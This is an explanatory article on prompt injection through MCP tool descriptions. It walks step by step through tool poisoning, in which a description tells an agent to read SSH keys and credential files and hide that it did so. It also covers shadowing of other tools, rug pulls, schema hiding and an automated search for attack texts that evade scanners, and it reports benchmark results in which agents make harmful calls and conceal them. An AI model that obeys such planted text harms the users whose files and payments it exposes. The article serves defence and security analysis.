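# Prompt injection through tool descriptions and the limits of traditional security controls

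## What does an AI agent read before it acts, and who writes that text?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text. Text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, makes the model act against the wishes of its user or developer. When models only answered questions, the usual damage was a bad answer. Once developers connected models to tools, an attack could do more harm, because a program that reads mail and pays bills can leak the mail or pay the wrong person. Much of what security engineers have learned over decades about handling hostile input still applies, but some of it doesn't, because prompt injection works through the meaning of the text.

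An agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by choosing and calling tools. The model itself only produces text, some of which takes the form of a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it. An ordinary program around the model, called the application, runs the tool. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. The application sends the model a request together with a list of tools, the model answers with a call, the application executes it, the application sends the output back, and the model either gives its final answer or makes another call. An agent repeats this loop until the task is done.

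### An invented assistant

Suppose a small lamp importer uses an AI assistant with four tools, which let it read the firm's email, look up customers in a database, pay invoices, and convert currencies through another company's service. The firm's developer has given the assistant a system prompt, a set of standing instructions including a £5,000 limit per payment. Each tool also has a tool description, which explains in ordinary language what the tool does and when the model should use it.

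The office manager asks the assistant to pay an invoice that a supplier, Keller, has emailed. The model first calls the email tool with "Keller" as the search term. The tool result, which is the text a tool returns after a call, contains one message with an invoice for 2,400 euros. The model then calls the converter to get the sum in pounds, and calls the payment tool with that sum and Keller's account number. The payment tool returns the bank's confirmation, and the model writes the office manager a one-line answer.

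The model produced four outputs in all. Before each one, it read the full text of the system prompt, the four tool descriptions, the request, and any earlier calls and their results. This included the description of the customer database every time, although the task had nothing to do with customers.

### One sequence of tokens

Before each output, the model reads all this text as a single sequence of tokens, called the context window. Tokens are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format on which it trained its gpt-oss models, gives a full example of such a sequence. It starts with system text, followed by the developer's instruction to use a friendly tone, the definitions of three tools, a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, a line of the model's reasoning, its call to the weather tool, and the tool's result. The sequence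 ends with a marker after which the model begins to write. The tool descriptions appear as comments on the line above each definition.

Reserved tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a label gives its role. The harmony guide ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, then tool. But the model applies this ranking itself, and no separate program enforces it. As *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts it, instructions and data share one context window, and no cryptographic barrier separates them.

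*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a test in which a passage's wording had more effect than its role label on how a model represented the passage's role. The test used a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations for identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the label. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's text. These figures come from one conversation and one fairly small open model, and the classifier detects what information the activations carry, not how the model uses it. However, the classifier's measure of role confusion predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across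 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

### How a stranger's description gets in

The importer's developer wrote three of the four tool descriptions. The converter's description came over the network through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a server offers tools and their descriptions to an agent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, its software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*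 (2026) gives a better indication of use, reporting over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory, which millions of people use every day.

The client, which is the part of the application that talks to MCP servers, sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with each tool's name, description and input schema, which specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The client then puts the descriptions into the context window. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* stresses that this happens before anyone has used a tool. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments only later, if the model picks the converter.

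The list of tools can also change after the first connection. Under the current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server can notify clients that its tools have changed, and the client then requests the list again. An input schema must be valid JSON Schema, and a tool name should be 1 to 128 characters long and use only characters from a short permitted list. But the specification sets no limit on the length or content of a tool's description, which it defines as a "Human-readable description of functionality".

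A tool description is supposed to influence the model. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, including when to use it and when not to. The MCP specification similarly advises that if a shopping tool's baskets expire after a day, its description should include that fact so that the model can take it into account.

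The position of tool descriptions in the prompt also matters. Anthropic's interface builds a special system prompt that puts the tool definitions before the developer's own system prompt. OpenAI's interface inserts them into the system message, and the harmony format puts them in the developer message, which ranks one level above the user's. An application that passes on MCP tools in the ordinary way therefore places the converter company's text among the developer's instructions. Newer OpenAI models can search for tools and load some descriptions only when a task needs them, so third-party text is present less often, but the same third party still writes it.

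### Who can change what

For the invented importer, the full inventory looks like this.

| Text in the context window | Who wrote it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The firm's developer | The developer |
| Descriptions of the email, customer and payment tools | The firm's developer | The developer |
| Description of the currency converter | The converter company | That company at any time, or anyone who takes over its server |
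| The request | The office manager | The office manager |
| Email: sender, date, message number | The mail service | The mail service |
| Email: subject, body, attachments | Whoever sent it | Anyone who knows the firm's address |
| Customer record | Staff, plus a notes field that customers fill in on the website | Staff and, for the notes, any customer |
| Converter's result | The converter company | That company, or anyone who takes over its server |
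| Payment confirmation | The bank | The bank |
| Earlier tool calls and reasoning | The model | Nobody directly, though every other row influences them |

The email takes up two rows because a single tool result can mix trusted and untrusted text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the fields of an email. The mail service generates the sender field, so an agent may rely on it, but an attacker can write anything in the subject and body.

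Choi and colleagues classify tool descriptions as instructions from the agent's developer and assume that the tools are benign. These assumptions hold for three of the importer's tools but not for the converter. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, places the system prompt inside the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure, and places plugin and tool output outside it. This division is also hard to apply to a third-party description, which arrives as a server's output and ends up in the system prompt.

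The effort an attacker needs varies widely from row to row. Emailing the firm takes almost no effort. To alter the converter's description, an attacker has to publish a malicious tool and get the importer to adopt it, or break into a legitimate tool's server. The altered description is then present in every task the assistant performs.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaking and semantic-layer exploits

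In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. An employee of the importer might type that the £5,000 limit no longer applies, hoping the model will follow this newer text over the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the agent reads while working, such as an email or a customer's note, and doesn't need to use the assistant at all. Tool poisoning is indirect injection in which the planted text is in a tool's name, description or schema.

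Choi and colleagues give the commonest form of indirect injection an exact definition. Write *I* for the instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's text. The attack succeeds when

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*).

In words, the model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had been among the instructions from the start. In another form of the attack, the planted text passes for trusted data and gives no command. A poisoned tool description requires a different left-hand side, because *A* is already in *I* before the user types anything.

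In jailbreaking, the adversary is typically the user, who tries to get past the model's safety training to obtain prohibited content. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses this aim to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) draws the distinction more precisely. A jailbreaker asks for something outside the agent's permitted objectives in every context, such as help with a biological weapon. A direct injection asks for something permissible in principle that a higher-ranking instruction forbids in this context, such as a pricing algorithm that an internal auditor might properly see. An agent can therefore withstand every jailbreak and still be vulnerable to direct injection. Both attacks come from an authenticated user, and *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*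 (2026) uses this to distinguish them from indirect injection, where the command comes from someone with no authority to give it. Usage varies, though. Dehghantanha classifies jailbreaks as direct prompt injection, while Ye and colleagues include only those that impersonate a higher-ranking role.

Suppose an email to the importer, apparently about Keller's invoice, contains an instruction for any assistant handling it to send the money to a different account, and the agent does so. The email is valid. The payment call names a real tool and passes an existing account number and a sum below the limit, and the bank receives the right credentials. A syntax check would find nothing wrong. This is a semantic-layer exploit, an attack that works through what a text means to the model while every message and call stays well formed. The agent has also used its own legitimate authority on behalf of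 someone who has none, a pattern known in security as the confused deputy. Agents also have plenty of ordinary bugs, which can be addressed with validation and patching. Dehghantanha cites a count of 19 such flaws in 11 agent frameworks that let an attacker run code on the machine.

### A test for traditional controls

Whether a traditional control can handle a risk depends on whether a fixed rule, using information the attacker does not control, can separate the attack from legitimate use. A fixed rule here is one that a program applies the same way every time, without interpreting what a text means. The standard remedy for SQL injection, in which input typed into a form becomes part of a database command, works this way. The rule has to stop the attack and still allow ordinary work. Barring the importer's assistant from reading outside email would stop every attack by email, but it would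 also remove most of the assistant's usefulness.

Such a rule can rarely rely on a message's wording alone. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) use the example "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary of the document containing this sentence, the sentence is content to summarize, and an agent that obeys it has fallen for an injection. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same sentence is a legitimate command. The two cases differ only in the user's task, which the attacker doesn't control, but someone or something has to interpret both the task and the sentence to compare them.

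Whether a request is an attack sometimes depends on a fact outside the text. Chang and colleagues describe an email asking for details of a share offering, which may be a proper request from a colleague or an attack by a stranger. Labelling the source can limit what the stranger's message causes. It helps less if the colleague is dishonest or the label is wrong, and even a trusted source has only limited authority to give orders.

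By this test, a traditional control covers the diverted payment. The importer's bookkeeper keeps a list of suppliers with their account numbers, and the payment tool blocks payments to any account that isn't on it. Nobody can edit that list by sending an email, and the tool can apply the rule without interpreting the email. The control causes some delay whenever a real supplier is new or changes banks.

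Suppose the office manager instead asks which of six unpaid invoices the firm should settle first, and one of the six emails contains a passage written to push its own invoice to the top. All six suppliers are on the list, and the assistant makes only a recommendation, not a payment. Honest suppliers also write that their invoices are urgent, and some are right, so a fixed rule would need a fact from outside the emails to tell the planted passage from an honest plea. The due dates in the firm's accounts might settle part of the order, but where two invoices fall due on the same day, the recommendation depends on what the suppliers wrote.

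## How does an attack through a tool description work?

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. In it, the company's researchers Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a widely used AI coding assistant.

### From the tool list to the stolen file

The researchers built an MCP server with one tool, which adds two numbers and has a third parameter for free text. They put an ordinary line about adding numbers in the tool's description. Below it, they wrote that the tool would fail unless the agent first read two files on the user's computer and passed their contents as the free text. One file was Cursor's own list of MCP servers, which typically holds credentials for other services. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. The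 researchers also instructed the agent not to mention the files and to fill its answer with an explanation of how addition works.

The attack then ran through the ordinary MCP exchange:

1. Cursor sends the `tools/list` request, and the server answers with the tool's name, description and input schema, all in valid form.
2. Cursor puts the description into the context window.
3. The user asks for the sum of two numbers.
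4. The model picks the adding tool, treats the description's demand as a precondition, and reads the two files.
5. The model calls the adding tool with the two numbers and the contents of the files.
6. The user confirms the call, and Cursor sends it to the attacker's server.

The theft is complete at the last step, and the server can still return the correct sum.

Models follow such instructions partly because real tools do have preconditions. A booking tool may need the customer's number from another tool first, and a good description will mention it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), who built the tool-poisoning benchmark *MCPTox*, concluded that an effective poisoned description imitates this pattern by giving a condition for acting, the harmful action, and a plausible reason. They also took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places bare commands in tool results, and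 moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode on, 0.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 41.8% of the attacks written for descriptions. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a command in a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, while the same command in a description is one item in a long list, with no indication of when it applies.

The adding tool's code was harmless. It took its arguments and returned a sum, so a reviewer who read only the code could easily have passed it. Tool poisoning differs from malicious code, which can work even if no language model is involved. For example, an email tool might have an honest description but contain code that secretly copies every message to a stranger. Tool poisoning also differs from ordinary programming errors, because a poisoned description works even when the software behaves as its developers intended.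 *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates it from the software flaws that receive entries in the public CVE catalogue, such as a server that lets anyone run commands on it.

### An attack that never calls the poisoned tool

The attack in the first experiment worked only if the model called the adding tool, because that call carried the files out. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with another adding tool. The researchers wrote in the adding tool's description that, because of a technical problem, the email tool must send every message to a certain address, which was the attacker's. Cursor then sent the user's emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

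Tool descriptions from different servers share one context window, so a sentence in one server's description can change how the model uses another server's tool.

The lamp importer's assistant has the same weakness. Suppose an attacker wrote in the currency converter's description that the firm's payment tool now requires all payments to go through a clearing account, and gave their own account number. The office manager then asks the assistant to pay a British supplier in pounds. The assistant doesn't need the converter for this, but it may still call the payment tool with the attacker's account number. The bookkeeper's list of approved accounts would block that payment too.

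An attacker has reason to make the agent misuse a familiar tool because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a call to that tool looks less suspicious, and the tool often has permissions that a user would not grant to a new one. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit tool poisoning when a poisoned tool's description leads the agent to misuse a legitimate, more powerful tool and the poisoned tool itself stays unused. A monitor that watches only the poisoned tool would record no activity.

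### What the user sees

Users could catch some of these attacks if their clients showed them the tool descriptions that the model sees. *mcp tool poisoning (2025)*, a short account of the same experiments, notes that these descriptions are typically hidden from users.

Cursor asked for confirmation before it ran the adding tool, but its dialog showed a simplified summary of the call, and even the expanded view left out the SSH key. In the shadowing experiment, the visible conversation contained only the trusted email tool. The attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the call, and the agent never mentioned that the recipient had changed.

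Later tests of other clients found a similar gap. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, report that Cline, a coding assistant, and Anthropic's command-line client show tool descriptions on a settings page during setup, but not when a tool runs. The approval dialogs in Cline and Claude Desktop include every argument, but a user has to scroll sideways to read a long one. An attacker can put stolen text at the far end of a long argument and count on the user to click "Approve" without scrolling.

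### Later changes and other hiding places

Reading the description at installation isn't enough, because the server can send a different one later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to attacks on package indexes, where an attacker can publish a harmless package and add malicious code in an update. Legitimate servers also change their descriptions, for example when a tool gains a feature, so a change doesn't prove an attack. A client can detect changes by storing a fingerprint of the approved description and checking each new version against it, but none of the 12 agent set-ups in the largest comparison so far did this.

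An attacker can also put the text in the input schema, where the model reads each parameter's name and any description of it. Huang and colleagues built a supposed logging tool with parameters for the name of another server, the name of the tool about to run, and the user's request that led to the call. The model could tell from the names what to put in each field. In the main description, they claimed priority over all other servers and told the agent to run the logging tool first. In Cursor, the tool ran before other tools and recorded what the user had asked for. It would pass a schema check because each parameter was ordinary text with a valid name.

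Attackers can also write their instructions in another language or in characters that don't appear on screen. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested both in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. Instructions in Chinese or German, presented as a compliance requirement, succeeded in 66.0% of tests. Instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 tests, but these appear to have used a single attack text, so other invisible text might still work.

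### Websites and skills

Websites can now offer tools too, through WebMCP, a proposed browser interface that lets a page describe its tools to an AI agent working in the browser. In guidance for developers of such agents, Google (2026) lists two main routes of attack. One is "malicious manifests", which hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description. The other is a tool result that contains a third party's text, such as a user comment. In October 2026, WebMCP was still in a public trial and subject to change, according to Google's overview page (2026).

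The weakness is more serious in a browser. A browser agent can act inside the user's logged-in session, so a successful attack may reach an account the user is logged in to. A page also registers its own tools, so the user doesn't have to install a server first.

Google (2026) also has advice for websites, which can label a tool's output as untrusted. This helps an honest shop whose pages carry customer reviews. It does little against a dishonest site, which can leave the label out, and the label covers only the tool's output, not its description. On the same page, Google recommends at most 500 characters for a tool description, 150 for a parameter description and 30 for a name. Short texts are easier to check, but an attack can fit within these limits. When Shaikh and Montaruli flagged every description over 500 characters, they caught only two of their 45 attack scenarios.

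Agent skills have a similar weakness. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Typically, the application first loads only the skill's name and a short description, which the model uses to decide when to open the rest. The description's author therefore has text in the context window even during tasks that never use the skill. The full instructions give the author more space for an attack, and the agent is supposed to follow them once it opens the folder.

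### Success rates in 2025

Wang and colleagues made the first large measurement of these attacks, using 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded which tools it tried to call. An attack counted as a success only if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with a legitimate tool. The reported number of test cases varies: it is 1,312 in later work, 1,348 in the paper's abstract, and 1,497 when the paper's counts for each attack type are added up.

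Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 34.3%. Attacks meant to change one argument of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks meant to make the agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request (26.7%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still less than 3% of the time. Most failed attacks did so because the model ignored the planted text, with no sign that it had recognized an attack.

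Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, and suggested that attacks exploit a model's skill at following instructions. Their best evidence is from Qwen3, a family of open models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Switching it on raised the attacks' success rate at all four sizes tested, for example from 23.7% to 58.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The evidence on size is weaker, because with reasoning on, the 14-billion version had a lower rate (27.1%) than the 8-billion one (41.8%).

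People had written and edited those attack texts with help from language models. Li and colleagues automated the work for the 548 MCPTox cases in which the poisoned tool stays unused. One model writes five candidate texts, a second judges whether each looks malicious, and a third plays the victim on a set of *m* sample requests, *q*₁ to *q*ₘ. The program looks for the planted text *S* that maximizes

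(1/*m*) Σᵢ **1**[victim(*q*ᵢ, tools, *S*) = target tool],

which is the share of sample requests that make the victim call the tool the attacker wants. A candidate loses points if the second model flags it. The best text goes into the next round, and the search stops after at most three rounds.

The success rate rose by more than ten percentage points in eight of the 12 model settings. It rose from 44.8% to 78.4% for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 66.0% to 66.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The generated texts were also harder to detect. With o1-mini as the judge, one scanner flagged 17.2% of the handwritten tools but only 1.0% of the generated ones.

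Li and colleagues' best-known result, a rise from 48.2% to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, should be read with some caution. Wang and colleagues had measured no more than 6.8% for the same model and type of attack. The two papers' baselines for most other models are much closer, so the GPT-3.5-turbo set-up probably differed in some way. Li and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

### Success rates on 2026 models

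Both of these benchmarks scored the tool calls a model proposed, but Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the tools. They gave agents access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned tools, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server acted as the attacker's and recorded whatever it received. On 22–24 July 2026, the researchers ran all 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups. Eleven of the set-ups were agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents), and the other was OpenAI's plain interface.

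Attacks succeeded in 2,113 tests, or 22.9% of those with a usable result. In 255 tests, about 3% of the total, the stand-in server received the secret, and in another 487 it received a request without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a harmful call that never reached the stand-in server. Most of these calls went to tools on the malicious server, which recorded them and sent nothing further. A real attacker would have received the contents of those calls, so 3% probably understates how often data would have leaked.

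The differences between models were far larger than this average suggests:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

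More capable models are no longer reliably more susceptible. Anthropic's newer models resisted far more attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral's newer large model as against its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is the effort each company puts into safety training, though they didn't test this directly. Refusals have also become more common in at least one model family. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests and cited the poisoned description as its reason.

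A model can recognize an attack and still carry it out. Ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, and in four of them it described the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call.

The low rates don't show that the best models are safe against a determined attacker. All 45 scenarios used or extended published techniques, so newer models may have been trained on similar attacks. Every model faced the same texts, whereas Li and colleagues' program rewrites attacks to get past a particular model. The 0.4% rate for Claude Fable 5 excludes dozens of runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced anything. The study included no Gemini models.

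Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's newer test. The tests differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the gap is that the model did little with tools in the newer test, and an agent that rarely completes a tool call will rarely complete a harmful one. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether the models could do the same tasks without poisoned text, so we can't tell from their data whether DeepSeek-R1 resisted the attacks or failed to use the tools.

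### Does the software around the model help?

None of the 12 set-ups checked what a description said before passing it to the model. Nine had similar overall attack success rates, between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed because of design choices made for other reasons. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects a tool whose name is already in use, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attack needed. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that this bypasses training on the usual format.

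Although the averages were similar, the gap between a given model's best and worst results across the nine set-ups was typically about ten percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will resist attacks equally well in every framework.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to the maintainers of four projects, who rejected them all. Replies from three of the projects left the checking to someone else. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft said that the documentation of its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and the maintainers of MCP's own software development kit pointed to the application's review of tool calls.

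In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tried four attacks on seven clients, all finished applications. They tested whether a poisoned tool could make the client read sensitive files, log the user's activity, create a disguised link, or download and run a script. "Partial" means an attack ran with warnings or limits.

| Client | Model | Read files | Log activity | Disguised link | Run script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
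| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
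| Cursor | Several, default setting | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

Huang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The three clients that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 each blocked three attacks and partly blocked one. Cursor, which did much worse, used a changing selection of models, so either the client or the model could be responsible. The script test is also a weak measure of poisoning, because Cursor and Cline ran the script only when "explicitly instructed" to.

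The client still made a difference in some cases. A text terminal can't show a link whose visible words hide its address, so Gemini CLI and Claude Code blocked that attack whatever the model did. Continue created the disguised link but showed the real address when the user hovered over it. Many of the other blocked attacks failed because the model refused, and a different model in the same client might not refuse.

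### How common are poisoned descriptions?

The clearest available figure is from a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers by Hasan and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite. It found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of the servers, or about 104, and ordinary security flaws in 7.2%. The 5.5% figure doesn't show how many of those servers an attacker built or how many people used them.

Harmless descriptions can look suspicious, which makes malicious ones hard to count. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner for commands, encoded text and unusual length on 125 descriptions from ten well-known public servers. It flagged nine of them, or 7.2%. Six of the nine directed the model to use a neighbouring tool instead, which is useful advice but also what a shadowing attack does. A survey that relied on a scanner like this could produce a rate near 5.5% even if none of the flagged descriptions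 were malicious.

There is even less evidence of real attacks. Researchers carried out every attack described above on test systems, and none of these studies documents a confirmed theft from a real user through a poisoned description. Google reports that prompt injection attacks on the web are increasing, but gives no separate figure for attacks through tool descriptions.

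## Why was SQL injection fixable, and does the fix carry over?

Tool poisoning and other indirect injections work because the model reads a stranger's text together with its instructions. Databases have had a similar weakness since the 1990s. Programs usually query databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker writes input that the database reads as part of the query. Programmers have a reliable fix for this, which raises the question of whether the same fix could work for agents.

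### One customer lookup, written two ways

The lamp importer's assistant has a tool that looks up customers by name. Suppose the developer wrote it to join three pieces of text: the start of a query, the name from the model's call, and a closing quotation mark. When the office manager asks about a customer called Moss, the tool sends the database this query:

```
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = 'Moss'
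```

Now suppose a stranger emails the firm and signs as `x' OR 'a'='a`. The office manager asks whether the sender is already a customer, and the model copies the name into its call. The tool sends:

```
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The first quotation mark in the stranger's name closes the quoted text that the developer opened, so the database reads what follows as SQL. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every customer, and the tool returns the firm's whole customer list.

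In a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, the developer writes a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The tool sends the name separately from the query. The database determines the query's structure first, then looks for a customer whose name consists of the stranger's 12 characters and finds none. This version also works for a customer called O'Brien, whose apostrophe would have broken the original.

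An older remedy is escaping, which means marking each quotation mark in the input so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. Escaping is easy to get wrong. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) describes an online shop whose code escaped the customer's name but also accepted a card type, which was a number and so had no quotation marks around it. An attacker could enter `2 OR 1=1` as the card type and get every card number in the database.

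### A formal test for injection

Su and Wassermann also gave the first formal definition of the attack. A database uses SQL's grammar to divide each query into nested units, which form a parse tree. In the query about Moss, the four letters of the name make up exactly one unit, a text value. The stranger's 12 characters start inside one comparison, include the word OR, and end inside another comparison, so the smallest unit that contains them all also contains some of the developer's own text.

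Let *U* be the set of units that the programmer allows as input, such as text values and numbers. A query built from the inputs *i*₁ to *i*ₙ is an attack if

1. the whole query has a valid parse tree, and
2. at least one input doesn't make up exactly one unit of that tree belonging to *U*.

The first condition leaves out queries that would fail to run anyway.

Su and Wassermann built the definition into a program called SQLCheck. It marks where each input begins and ends, then parses the query with a version of the grammar that accepts those marks only around a permitted unit. They proved that this method lets a query through exactly when the query is grammatical and isn't an attack under the definition. In tests on five web applications, each written in two programming languages, SQLCheck blocked all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds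 per query.

Nobody had designed those attacks to beat SQLCheck, and an attacker who guessed the random marks could have got past the version Su and Wassermann tested. They described how to close that gap. SQLCheck's protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so rewording one doesn't help the attacker.

A parameterised query enforces a strict form of the same rule, in which every input must be a single value. The attacker can't change the developer's part of the query, so this rule meets the test for a traditional control.

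The rule protects less when an application has to accept more than single values. Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users save and reuse search conditions, so *U* has to include whole conditions. The rule then accepts a condition that is always true as a very broad search. The parse tree can show that an input is a condition, but not whether the application should run it.

### Why a prompt passes the test and still fails

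A prompt has a grammar only at the outermost level, where a format such as harmony uses reserved tokens to separate the messages. The email telling the importer's assistant to pay a different account sits inside one tool message, where the application meant to put it, so it passes Su and Wassermann's test even though the model may still follow it.

Copying the reserved tokens to end the message early is the closest equivalent to the quotation mark in the stranger's name, and the test would catch an attacker who did this. An application can filter out exact copies, but loose imitations may also fool a model. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that many applications fill prompt templates with outside text, which makes the boundary between instruction and data "purely textual".

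Parsing the email wouldn't help, because the request to send a completed report, from Chang and colleagues' example, has the same grammar whether it is content or a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the specific reason the SQL fix doesn't transfer. A parser can separate code from data in SQL because the grammar distinguishes them, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

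Even a perfect grammar would help little unless the software reading the text also enforced it. A database executes only what it has parsed as a command, so a text value can't run, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate step for determining which text is a command.

### The NCSC's warning

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads defenders to expect a complete fix. SQL distinguishes instructions, which the database carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

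David C had noticed that many colleagues with experience in web security assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection. A team that makes this mistake may buy a filtering product, consider the problem solved, and give the agent access it shouldn't have. He advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary, non-AI safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

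The history of SQL injection makes him more worried. The attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

The next-token argument doesn't prove that separating instructions from data is impossible. A computer's memory also stores programs and data as the same kind of bytes, and hardware designers later let the operating system mark regions of memory as non-executable. But the processor enforces that mark, and nothing stored in the region can change how it does so. Marks in a prompt are more text for the model to read, and training a model to respect them makes it less likely to obey planted text but doesn't rule it out. David C is right to say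 only that there's "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

### Where the comparison came from

Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection since it was named. The AI company Preamble privately reported the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). An early public study called it "command injection". That September, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3 would obey a command in a sentence it had been asked to translate. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), because developers were joining instructions and user input into one string, as careless programmers had done with SQL.

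Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query that would let developers send instructions and data to the model separately. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that attacks in the input field still worked. Goodside tried the equivalent of escaping by quoting the user's text in a standard data format, but another programmer soon found an attack that appeared to get past it.

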